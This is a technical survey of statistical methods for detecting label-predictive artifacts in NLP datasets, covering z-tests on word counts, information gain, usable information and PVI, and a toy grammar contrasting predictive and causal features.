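Poliak and colleagues ranked words by p(label|word), the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, and ignored words that occurred fewer than five times. Seven of their top ten words for contradiction concern sleep or absence. They found much weaker links in Multiple Premise Entailment, a dataset whose hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions and whose annotators only judged the pairs. The most frequent of the top words for contradiction in that dataset was "sitting", and 51 per cent of its occurrences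 had that label. The hypothesis-only classifier did no better on the dataset than guessing the most common label.

A list of words does not always explain a classifier's success. In FrameNet Plus, another of the ten datasets, few common words were strongly linked to a label, yet the classifier scored 61 per cent, while always guessing the most common label would score 57. The dataset's creators had made non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in words that did not fit, which often produced bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses by hand. Among those the classifier correctly labelled entailed, 88 per cent were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of those it correctly labelled not entailed. Screening words one at a time would miss a cue such as bad grammar.

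In a third dataset, the classifier learned that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues do not consider this use of world knowledge strictly wrong, but it makes the premise unnecessary.

To measure how much such cues inflated full models' scores, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether fastText had predicted the label correctly from the hypothesis alone. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4 per cent on the examples that fastText got right and 72.7 per cent on the rest. Reliance on cues in the hypothesis would produce such a gap, although some of the remaining examples may be difficult for other reasons.

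### A significance test for every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced PMI, and the smoothing or minimum counts that it needs, with a significance test. For a word that occurs n times, let p̂ be the share of its occurrences with a given label, and p₀ the share expected if the word told a reader nothing. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ for a word unrelated to the label. SNLI has three balanced labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in the vocabulary at a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, so a word needs a z of about 4.96 to be significant.

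Solving for p̂ shows that a word is flagged only if at least 1/3 + 2.34/√n of its n occurrences have the same label. The threshold is 86 per cent for a word that occurs 20 times and 34.6 per cent for one that occurs 33,000 times, and a word that occurs 12 times or fewer can never be flagged. A PMI ranking, by contrast, applies the same cutoff to p̂ however often the word occurs. The words with the highest z were "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment.

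Two phrases from Román Jaimes's published counts illustrate the difference. "Nobody has" is a rare, strong cue for contradiction, and "in the" is a common, weak one. The scores below are new calculations that use the same assumptions as before about how occurrences divide among examples and labels.

| | "nobody has" | "in the" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 340 | 33,127 |
| Share in contradictions | 100% | 42% |
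| PMI with contradiction (bits) | 1.585 | 0.33 |
| PMI after adding 100 to each count (bits) | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| z for contradiction | 26 | 33 |

PMI ranks "nobody has" far above "in the", even after smoothing, while gain and z both rank "in the" higher. Gain and z agree because z² is usually close to the G statistic, which is proportional to the gain. When a phrase always occurs with one label, z² is 2 times its number of occurrences and G is about 2.2 times that number. For mild skews the two are nearly equal, provided that the phrase occurs equally often with each of the other labels. A ranking by gain would therefore also have found the mildly skewed common words. The z-statistic adds a significance threshold and a separate score for each label.

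Gardner and colleagues count a word twice if it occurs twice in the same example. The two occurrences always share a label, so they are not independent evidence, and counting both makes z somewhat too large.

The choice of p₀ also matters when the labels are unbalanced. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible as common sense. Only about 22 per cent were plausible, so the paper set p₀ to each label's share of the dataset. With p₀ = 0.5, almost any common word would have seemed to predict "implausible". Using the label's share instead makes the test much less sensitive to cues for the more common label. With the paper's vocabulary of 3,852 words, even a word that occurs only in implausible statements must occur about 75 times to be flagged.

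### Why more data does not remove a biased link

Gardner and colleagues also proposed a simple model of how such links arise. In it, a task has two labels, which are equally likely whether or not a text contains a certain word. A person building a dataset draws examples at random. Whenever the word appears with label 0, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws another.

Of the examples that contain the word, half have label 1, and the person keeps all of them. The other half have label 0, and the person keeps a fraction 1 − r. In the finished dataset,

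P(label 1 | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is one half, and it rises to 1 as r approaches 1. With three labels, and the same rejection rate for both unwanted labels, the formula becomes 1/(3 − 2r). The observed share for "in the" then corresponds to a rejection rate of about 31 per cent, and the share for "nobody" to 99.7 per cent. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation to the result of many kinds of human bias, and do not suggest that workers reject examples this way.

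The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data by the same process brings p̂ closer to 1/(2 − r), not to one half. More data also makes the link easier to detect, since z grows with the square root of n. If r is 0.1, the word's share settles at 52.6 per cent, and the test for 28,000 words would typically flag the word once it had occurred about 8,900 times.

The number of flagged words depends on a dataset's size as well as its bias. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their test on a random 24 per cent of SNLI, far fewer words were significant, although the collection process was the same. Comparing the number of flagged words in two datasets is fair only if the samples are the same size.

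Hiring more annotators can help if their biases differ, because their habits partly cancel out. It does not help with habits they all share, such as those that come from the instructions.

### Whether trained models learned the links

A link between a word and a label matters more if models learn it. Gardner and colleagues tested whether models do, using two language models: ALBERT, which other researchers had fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller dataset for the same kind of task. They assigned every word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which its z was highest, then picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest for each label.

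Gardner and colleagues gave the model each word on its own, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities it assigned to the word's label. On SNLI, the average was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points, which they attribute to RTE being about a hundredth the size of SNLI.

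These figures show that the models associated the words with the labels, but a single word is a very unnatural input, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence. The high-z groups probably also included strong cues such as "nobody", whose z is about 68, so the averages do not isolate the effect of mildly skewed words.

### The claim that every single-word link is spurious

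A significant z shows that a feature and a label are linked, but an auditor still has to decide whether the link is spurious. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, every such link is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which every label is equally likely given any single feature, so every feature has an information gain of zero. They think datasets meant to test language understanding should meet this condition.

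They argue that the meaning of a text comes from how its words combine, and that each word alone carries very little information about the meaning of the whole. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark. The link between the word and the label reflects how people write reviews, and a model that exploits it has learned this pattern instead of how words form meaning. A test set that contains the same link cannot show which of the two a model has learned.

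Gardner and colleagues accept that the link between "amazing" and the label is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. So even on their account, whether the word is a spurious cue depends on the system's purpose. They also admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, though they consider single words uncontroversial.

One of Gardner and colleagues' examples is hard to reconcile with a broad version of the claim. They applied the test to sentences in which a phrase could attach to either a verb or a noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", using verb-preposition pairs as features. The pair "have" and "of" nearly always predicted attachment to the noun. They do not count this as an artifact, because English grammar makes the answer almost certain.

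Others dispute the claim for single words too. They argue that such links arise naturally in most language datasets and, in Friedman and colleagues' summary of the objection, that it takes domain expertise to tell which are harmful. *UNMASK* defines an artifact just as broadly, as any attribute that changes the probability of a label, but tests separately whether a model relies on it. If Gardner and colleagues are right, auditors can treat every flagged word as a defect in the dataset, but otherwise someone has to judge each word on the list.

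### Patterns of grammar ranked by information gain

Single words cannot express a cue such as "the hypothesis changes the subject from a man to a woman". To find such cues, Friedman and colleagues used grammar induction, in which a program learns rules for building the sentences of a dataset out of smaller phrases. The program learns these rules without the labels, then finds the most probable way to build each text. Every phrase used in building the text becomes a yes/no feature. For sentence pairs, the rules build both sentences at once, so a feature can record that one word replaced another or that the second sentence added a word.

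Friedman and colleagues ranked these features by information gain on four datasets, after adding 1 to each count. IMDb contains film reviews, and SUBJ contains sentences labelled subjective or objective. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, labelled by whether they are paraphrases. For SNLI, the team used 65,000 of the shorter training pairs, with the labels balanced. The table lists some of the high-ranking patterns.

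| Dataset | Pattern | Training examples | Share with the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Low ratings, such as "4/10" | 429 | 96.8% negative |
| IMDb | High ratings, such as "8/10" | 486 | 98.8% positive |
| SUBJ | "The film", "this movie" | 980 | 86.3% subjective |
| SNLI | Subject replaced by an opposite, such as "man" by "woman" | 1,235 | 91.1% contradiction |
| SNLI | Verb replaced by an opposite, such as "standing" by "sitting" | 695 | 92.6% contradiction |
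| SNLI | Adjective added, such as "tall" | 1,945 | 72.1% neutral |
| SNLI | Subject made more general, such as "a man" to "a person" | 9,009 | 45.7% entailment |
| QQP | Both questions on the same popular topic, such as "world war" | 2,179 | 82.9% paraphrase |

The grammar grouped different ways of rating a film, such as letter grades and stars, under one symbol without starting from a list of ratings. The SUBJ patterns reflect the dataset's sources, since the subjective sentences came from film reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries.

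A new calculation from the SNLI counts gives an information gain of about 0.021 bits for replacing the subject with an opposite, three times the gain for "nobody" in the full dataset. Making the subject more general has a gain of about 0.008 bits because the pattern is common, even though it is only weakly linked to the label.

Replacing "man" with "woman" is often a legitimate reason to answer "contradiction", so the ranking alone cannot show that a model has taken a shortcut. Friedman and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the same data and tested it on validation examples in which a pattern appeared with a label other than its usual one. When the hypothesis replaced the verb with an opposite, BERT's accuracy was 99.4 per cent on contradictions and 55.6 per cent on the other examples. It did worse on the exceptions for 17 of the 18 patterns tested on SNLI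 and QQP. But exceptions to the strongest patterns are rare, so some of these accuracies are based on few examples.

They also edited examples to test specific ideas about what BERT had learned. For the premise "Two black dogs splash around on the beach", they took a hypothesis about the dogs playing with a ball and made the ball white. Black dogs can play with a white ball, so the correct answer was "neutral". BERT answered "contradiction" in 71 per cent of 281 such cases, which suggests that it responded to a pair of opposite adjectives even when they described different things. Adding an adjective such as "sad" to the subject of a contradiction made BERT answer "neutral" in 46 per cent of cases. Replacing a subject such as "man" with "person" in a non-entailed hypothesis made it answer "entailment" in 22 per cent.

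These rates include only examples that BERT had labelled correctly before the edit. Some examples had several edited versions, and Friedman and colleagues counted an error if BERT gave the linked label for any of them, so the rate for a single edit may be lower.

### When one label fills the top of the list

Information gain adds up what a feature reveals about all the labels, so if one label has many strong cues, they can displace cues for the other labels in a ranking. Forman (2004), in *A Pitfall and Solution in Multi-Class Feature Selection for Text Classification*, called this the siren pitfall. He encountered it at Hewlett-Packard, where standard feature selection had failed on a task of sorting technical support documents. In one of his examples, a program files email into folders, one of which contains only German messages. Common German words would dominate the ranking, and few of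 the features that separate the other folders would be selected.

Forman demonstrated the problem on abstracts of computer science papers, 50 on each of 36 topics. He selected the 500 words with the highest information gain and trained a classifier on them. Its average F-measure, a score that penalises both missed documents and false alarms, was 50 per cent. For some topics, none of the words that best identified them were among the 75 with the highest gain overall.

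His solution was to rank the words separately for each topic against all the others, then build the list by taking the next-best word from each topic's ranking in turn. With the same number of words, the average F-measure rose to 61.2 per cent. Taking each word's highest score for any single topic does not solve the problem, because the highest scores can still all come from one easy topic.

Forman wanted to choose useful features, but the pitfall also affects someone looking for harmful ones. Friedman and colleagues found that the contradiction label had the most strongly predictive patterns in SNLI, so an auditor who read only the top of a combined list could miss most of the cues for the other two labels. Separate lists for each label, like those in the 2018 audits, avoid this problem.

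### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use these statistics to change datasets as well as to inspect them. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used the z-statistic as a filter. Their program adds examples to a new dataset in batches, recalculates z for every feature, and rejects any example that contains one of the most biased features for its label. The features include words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length and the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on SNLI to write new examples, the filter removed about 85 per cent of them, because the model had learned to reproduce SNLI's cues. *FinNLI* (2025) describes using the same filter to build an NLI dataset from financial texts, with hypotheses written by two language models.

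Román Jaimes ranks two-word phrases by log-weighted LMI, takes SNLI examples that contain the top phrases, and has a language model minimally edit the premise so that the correct label changes. The hypothesis stays the same, so a phrase such as "nobody is" now occurs equally often with contradiction and entailment. A model trained on these pairs of original and edited examples, mixed with ordinary SNLI examples, labelled both members of a pair correctly 81.0 per cent of the time, up from 63.5 per cent, while its accuracy on the original data fell by one point.

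The text of the edited test set still gives some information about the label. "Nobody is" never occurs with the neutral label, which makes up a sixth of the examples. By a new calculation, seeing the phrase lowers the uncertainty about the label from 1.48 bits to 1 bit. Checking only that a phrase is evenly split between two labels can miss what it reveals about a third. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 49.3 per cent on this set, compared with 41.7 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

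Researchers still commonly check old and new datasets with classifiers that see only part of the input. *ESNLIR* (2025) reports that models given only the premises of a new Spanish dataset scored about 25 points lower than models given both sentences. The paper concludes that the dataset is largely free of artifacts, but notes that words unique to one label, including misspellings and names, may have helped the premise-only models.

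The accuracy of a hypothesis-only test depends heavily on the classifier. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives a hypothesis-only accuracy of 57.7 per cent for SNLI, and Román Jaimes reports 61.6 per cent, both lower than the figures from 2018. The hypotheses have not changed, so the highest accuracy is the best guide to how much they reveal about the label, and a low score from one weak classifier does not show that a dataset is free of these clues. Rankings of individual features are similarly limited because they only cover features that a person or program has listed. Some newer systems use language models to propose candidates.

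## Overlap in SNLI and slurs in a hate-speech dataset, measured by what a model can use

Some candidate cues take too many distinct values for a table of counts to be useful. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much the words that a hypothesis shares with its premise reveal about the label. Each value of this feature is a piece of text, and nearly every value occurs only once, apart from very short overlaps such as "a man". The plug-in estimate is therefore close to the full 1.585 bits of label entropy, as it is for a serial number, whatever the true gain is. The auditor could reduce the overlap to a number, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, but this would lose the information about which words are shared.

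Another option is to train a model on the feature and measure how much the feature improves its label predictions on unseen examples. A serial number then scores about zero, because nothing the model memorised applies to a new text.

### Predicting the label with and without the input

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. It starts with a family V of models, each of which takes an input and returns a probability for every label. The models also accept a null input, ∅, which provides no information. If f[x](y) is the probability that model f gives to label y after seeing x, then

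H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information. The loss being averaged is log loss, which is 1 bit when a model gives the correct label a probability of one half. Xu and colleagues require that the model family V can always ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals information gain. A smaller family that can still match the label frequencies gives at most the same amount.

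*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) gives a procedure for text. The auditor fine-tunes one copy of a model on the training examples and a second copy on the same labels with every input replaced by an empty string. The second copy can learn only how common each label is. The auditor then computes each copy's average log loss on held-out examples and subtracts the first copy's loss from the second's. To measure a feature, the auditor removes everything else from the texts and repeats the procedure.

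Each feature needs a new fine-tuning run, so screening 28,000 words this way is impractical. For single words, Ethayarajh and colleagues instead delete the word from the input of a model they have already trained and record how much the loss rises.

### A label that a weak model cannot read

Encryption shows why the choice of family matters. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original, since unlimited computation could recover the original, but most readers can't learn the plans from it.

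A small constructed example shows the same effect. The labels 0 and 1 are equally common. Each text has a random key digit k, which is 0 or 1, and a code digit c, which equals the label when k is 0 and the opposite label when k is 1. The two digits together determine the label, so the pair has an information gain of 1 bit.

If the family is logistic regression, a model gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^−(a + bc + dk)), where a, b and d can take any values. With all three set to zero, the model gives each label a probability of 50 per cent, and its average loss is 1 bit per text. Each digit on its own is independent of the label, so the average loss has zero slope in every direction at that point. The loss is convex, so this is its minimum, and the usable information is 0.

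Usable information rises to 1 bit if we add a third input that is 1 when the two digits differ and 0 when they match. This input is the label itself, so logistic regression can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Information gain cannot rise, because the new input is computed from the old ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can hold a lot of information about a label in a highly nonlinear form that a limited model can make little use of.

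### A score for each example

Usable information is an average, and Ethayarajh and colleagues also define the quantity being averaged. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an example is

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where g′ is the model trained with inputs and g the model trained without them. If g gives each SNLI label a third and g′ gives the correct label 90 per cent, the PVI is log₂(0.9/0.333), or 1.43 bits. PVI is negative when the input makes the model less confident in the recorded label.

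Strongly negative scores often point to labelling errors. One SNLI test pair has a premise about a woman laughing, the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing" and the label "entailment". Its PVI under BERT is −7.9 bits, so BERT gave the recorded label a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

### The words that premise and hypothesis share

In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) built ten pass-or-fail dataset tests based on usable information. Each test requires an estimate to be above or below a tolerance, which they set at 0.01 bits. For SNLI, the test passes if the overlapping words alone provide less than 0.01 bits.

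They masked every token that did not occur in both sentences, fine-tuned the language model T5-base on what remained, and measured 0.289 bits of usable information about the label. The full sentence pairs gave 0.969 bits. SNLI fails the test because the overlap alone gave almost 30 per cent as much information as the full pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier made a similar measurement with BERT, and had also tested several other reduced versions of the input. The table gives the mean PVI for each label in bits. The last column is a new calculation that assumes the labels are equally common.

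| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Both, tokens shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Overlapping tokens only | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |

The two figures for overlap nearly agree, but BERT extracts more information from the full text than T5 does, so overlap makes up a smaller share for BERT, 25 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the units, because Zhang and colleagues average over the tokens of the answer, which divides a label's bits among its tokens if it has several.

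BERT extracts 0.57 bits of information about the label from the hypotheses alone. Apart from sampling error, this is a lower bound on how much information the hypotheses contain about the label, and it is higher than the 0.34-bit bound from Fano's inequality.

Overlap is less clearly a spurious cue than the test result suggests. Zhang and colleagues reason that the words that do *not* overlap should decide the answer. But Ethayarajh and colleagues find it unsurprising that overlap helps most with entailment, because the simplest way to write a true hypothesis is to copy part of the premise. The measurement also mixes how many words overlap with which words they are, since the model has access to both. An auditor worried only about the share of repeated words would have to measure it separately.

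### Offensive words in tweets

DWMW17 is a set of tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Ethayarajh and colleagues picked 50 potentially offensive words after a quick look through the data. The list contains racial and homophobic slurs, ordinary swear words, and terms such as "redneck". BERT could extract 0.724 bits of information about the label from the full tweets, and 0.490 bits, or 68 per cent as much, from tweets stripped of all but the listed words.

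Zhang and colleagues made the same measurement with DistilGPT2, a small language model, and a hand-picked list of offensive words. The tweets gave the model 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and the offensive words alone gave it 0.563 bits, or 87 per cent as much.

They do not treat this as simply a defect, because a hate-speech dataset in which slurs predicted nothing would be strange. They want the words to be useful but not sufficient. Their "insufficiency" test checks the second condition by measuring how much the full text adds for a model that already has the words. DWMW17 passes at a tolerance of 0.01 bits but fails at 0.1, which they consider equally valid if no single feature should dominate. The result also depends on the model. By subtraction, the rest of the tweet adds about 0.09 bits for DistilGPT2 and 0.23 bits for BERT, so with BERT the dataset would pass at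 either tolerance.

To test whether the offensive words merely signal a negative tone, Ethayarajh and colleagues first gave BERT the output of a sentiment classifier. The words still added 0.482 bits, nearly all of their original 0.490.

Slurs were the strongest indicators of the hate-speech label under the deletion method, but in-group variants of the same slurs, which are common in African-American Vernacular English, indicated the "offensive" label. Ethayarajh and colleagues interpreted this as support for earlier findings that the labels are biased against that dialect. If so, a model that uses the full text of each tweet and predicts these labels well would still reproduce the bias.

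### Length and other cues in preference data

Developers train language models on preference data, which is pairs of responses with the better one labeled. Zhang and colleagues ran the widest range of tests on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments in which upvotes determine which comment is labeled better. The feature they tested was the difference in length between the two comments.

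For the tests that need a text without the feature, they repeated the shorter comment until it was as long as the other. To measure what the text adds beyond another input, they compared a model trained on that input alone with one trained on that input joined to the text. The table lists all ten tests and the estimates for SHP.

| What T5-base can use | Test passes above 0.01 bits | Test passes below 0.01 bits | Length in SHP (bits) |
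|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text | Viability | Unviability | 0.117 |
| The feature alone | Applicability | Inapplicability | 0.066 |
| The text without the feature | Non-exclusivity | Exclusivity | 0.031 |
| The whole text, beyond the feature | Insufficiency | Sufficiency | 0.069 |
| The whole text, beyond the text without the feature | Necessity | Redundancy | 0.073 |

The difference in length alone gives T5 more than half as much usable information as the comments themselves. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, where crowd workers chose between two model responses, it gives 0.037 bits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length cue is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data, which is a lot to infer from one dataset of each kind. The 0.031 bits for comments of equal length may also include some length information, because repetition shows which comment was originally shorter.

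To test whether the length cue affects training, they removed every SHP pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, then trained Mistral-7B, a larger language model, on the remaining 110,000 of 199,000 examples. Its average response shrank from 108.8 words to 56.6, while its accuracy at picking the preferred comment fell by only 0.11 percentage points. This change in what the model writes is better evidence that length matters than any measurement in bits.

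PVI can also guide the filtering. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, Zhang and colleagues dropped the examples with negative PVI, about 18 per cent of the total. The trained model then gave the preferred response a higher probability in 64.6 per cent of test pairs, up from 60.4 per cent without filtering. Removing as many examples at random gave 60.7 per cent. Of the eight examples with the lowest PVI, they judged three mislabelled and three ambiguous. On UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, the same filter removed nearly half the examples but made little difference to accuracy.

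### How far to trust an estimate

Plug-in estimates of information gain tend to be too high, but held-out estimates of usable information tend to be too low, because any flaw in the trained model raises its loss and lowers the estimate by the same amount.

Training for too long is one such flaw. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four models on SNLI for ten epochs (passes through the data). The estimates peaked early and were lowest at the tenth epoch, although test accuracy had barely slipped. Training on too little data is another flaw. When they trained BERT on growing fractions of SNLI, 80 per cent of the examples gave the same estimate as the full set. An auditor with a smaller dataset can plot the estimate against the number of training examples. If the curve is still rising at the end, the estimate is too low.

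The SHP results allow a rough check on the size of the errors. A model given both the whole text and the equal-length version should do at least as well as one given only the whole text, since it can ignore the addition. But the third and fifth rows of the table sum to 0.104 bits, less than the 0.117 in the first row. The gap of 0.013 bits must come from training or from limits on input length. Since this gap is larger than the tolerance of 0.01, results close to the tolerance mean little.

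Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the model family, but it is too loose to help here. Even without the complexity term, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 bits with 90 per cent confidence would take about 12 million examples. This figure comes from a new calculation, which assumes that every model gives each label a probability of at least 0.7 per cent.

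Estimates can also be negative, although the true quantity can't be. Zhang and colleagues tested whether rarer words make a Reddit comment more popular. The estimate was 0.006 bits for SHP as a whole, but −0.086 for one subreddit. If they averaged one model's scores within each subreddit, the negative figure may mean that a pattern the model learned from other subreddits misleads it in this one. If they trained a separate model for each subreddit, the negative figure is an estimation error, and it is larger than the estimate for length.

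In *When Does Text Inform?*, Andrews and Mengaldo (2026) recommend comparing an estimate with the same estimate on shuffled data instead of with zero, because the bias then largely cancels. They tested six estimators on artificial time series with text notes that were correct, incorrect or irrelevant. All six ranked the correct notes highest. Several correctly ranked incorrect notes above irrelevant ones, since a model can learn to expect the opposite of what a reliably wrong note predicts. Their version of usable information measures the gain in variance explained by a linear model, so its values are not in bits.

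A result near zero is the hardest to interpret, because the model may have failed to learn something that another model would use. Zhang and colleagues found that the non-English text in UltraFeedback gave T5 only 0.0003 bits, and concluded that the dataset is effectively monolingual. But T5 was pretrained overwhelmingly on English text, so the low figure may be due more to T5's limitations than to the contents of UltraFeedback.

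### Subtracting the surface cues from the task

In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) estimated how much a model must learn about a task once the surface cues are taken away. They trained a small neural network on a few numbers, such as the rates of punctuation and of common function words, and a language model on the full text. Their estimate of task-specific information is the drop in log loss from the first model to the second.

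| Dataset | Task-specific information (nats) | Also subtracting overlap (nats) | Maximum label entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| IMDb | 0.43 | – | 0.69 |
| Yelp | 0.41 | – | 0.69 |
| QQP | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that MNLI requires about 0.25 nats more task-specific information than IMDb. However, MNLI has three labels and IMDb has two, so MNLI's labels can carry more information. Each dataset's figure is 62 per cent of its maximum in the last column.

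The derivation by Zhu and colleagues assumes that the surface cues are independent of the part of the text that matters for the task. This is hard to believe for overlap, since copying from the premise is also a way to write an entailment. Without the assumption, the subtraction still measures what the text adds beyond the listed cues, which is the quantity behind the insufficiency test. But it is a mistake to call this remainder linguistic knowledge. "Nobody" is not a listed cue, so a model that links it to contradiction gets credit for understanding the task. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every shortcut, and each one they add lowers the estimate.

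They also ignore the errors of the two trained models. In simulations with up to ten yes/no inputs, the loss was within 0.04 nats of the true conditional entropy in 99.5 per cent of cases. That is reassuring for the small network, but it can't show how far a language model is from the best possible prediction on real sentences.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied usable information to problems other than finding dataset artifacts. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses PVI to select a smaller training set for natural language inference. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measures how much a description of a person reveals about the ratings they give, and *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) scores images by what a limited classifier can learn from them. In theoretical work, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose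 a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The measure excludes whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

The largest application is a study of six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, had GPT-5-mini select or pass over each product, then measured how much information about that decision a fine-tuned Llama model could extract from the listing's text. Listings from before ChatGPT's release provided 0.645 bits out of a possible 1, and later ones provided 0.143 bits more. To check whether AI-assisted writing explained the rise, they had GPT-5-mini rephrase the older listings, which added only 0.019 bits.

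Frey and Ethayarajh balanced the two decisions, because a lopsided split makes the estimates noisy, and repeated the analysis with other models in both roles. The increase remained positive and significant each time. They acknowledge that fine-tuning is not guaranteed to find the best model in the family, and that the data are observational, so the increase after ChatGPT's release does not show that ChatGPT caused it.

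## A toy grammar in which gain and causal effect come apart

Information gain and usable information both measure how well a feature predicts the label, but not whether changing the feature would change the label. This difference is hard to study in real text because the full process that produced the text is unknown. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) therefore invented a tiny language of food reviews and specified every rule that generates them. Eisenstein leaves the probabilities as symbols, so the figures in bits for these reviews are new calculations.

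### How the reviews arise

Every review has a food, a linking phrase and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". The linking phrase may contain a negation ("wasn't"), and the adjective is either favourable or unfavourable. The label is the sentiment, positive or negative.

The reviews come from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. The top rule determines the food and the sentiment together, so some pairs can be more common than others. Lower rules determine how the review expresses the sentiment. A positive review can use a plain linking phrase with a favourable adjective ("was delicious") or a negation with an unfavourable one ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative review uses either a plain linking phrase with an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing") or a negation with a favourable one ("wasn't delicious").

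Eisenstein adds a causal model, which specifies what would happen if someone edited the text. The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the adjective. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" therefore leaves the label positive, while changing "was" to "wasn't" makes it negative.

A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes an example's correct label. In the toy grammar, sentiment is counterfactually invariant to the food, but not to the linking phrase or the adjective. This invariance depends on how texts get their labels, which a table of counts does not show.

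### A gain without an effect

Suppose that half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and that 75 per cent of the pizza reviews are positive, compared with 25 per cent of the sushi reviews. Half of all reviews are then positive, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the food is known, the entropy is

−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

The food therefore has an information gain of 0.19 bits, 28 times that of "nobody" in SNLI, although swapping the food never changes the sentiment. A classifier that reads only the food is right 75 per cent of the time, but its accuracy falls to 25 per cent in a town where people prefer sushi and the percentages are reversed.

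Balancing the data so that both foods have the same share of positive reviews removes this gain but doesn't change the adjective's gain. If one review in ten contains a negation, whatever its sentiment, then 90 per cent of positive reviews and 10 per cent of negative ones have a favourable adjective, which gives the adjective a gain of 0.53 bits. The adjective also has a causal effect, since replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. But the food would have the same gain if 90 per cent of pizza reviews and 10 per cent of sushi reviews were positive.

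### An effect without a gain

In the example where one review in ten contains a negation, "wasn't" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so its gain is 0. Yet adding it to any plain review reverses the label. The adjective still has a large gain, so a screen based on gain would find the adjective but miss "wasn't".

If half the reviews of each sentiment contain a negation, the screen finds neither half. The four possible combinations are then equally common:

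| Linking phrase | Adjective | Sentiment | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | delicious | positive | 1/4 |
| wasn't | disappointing | positive | 1/4 |
| was | disappointing | negative | 1/4 |
| wasn't | delicious | negative | 1/4 |

One of the two rows with "was" is positive and the other is negative, so p(positive | was) is 1/2, the same as p(positive). The same is true of the rows with "wasn't", so the linking phrase has a gain of 0. The adjective also has a gain of 0, for the same reason. But each combination of linking phrase and adjective has only one label, so knowing both parts removes all uncertainty, and together they have a gain of 1 bit. This pattern is called exclusive or, because the review is negative when exactly one of the two parts is unfavourable.

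The linking phrase and the adjective have the same structure as the key digit and code digit in the earlier example of usable information, from which logistic regression could learn nothing. If pizza reviews remain 75 per cent positive, the best logistic regression on single words ignores the linking phrase and the adjective and predicts from the food alone. Balancing the words that determine the label while leaving the food unbalanced would thus lead a simple model to rely on the one word that has no effect on the label.

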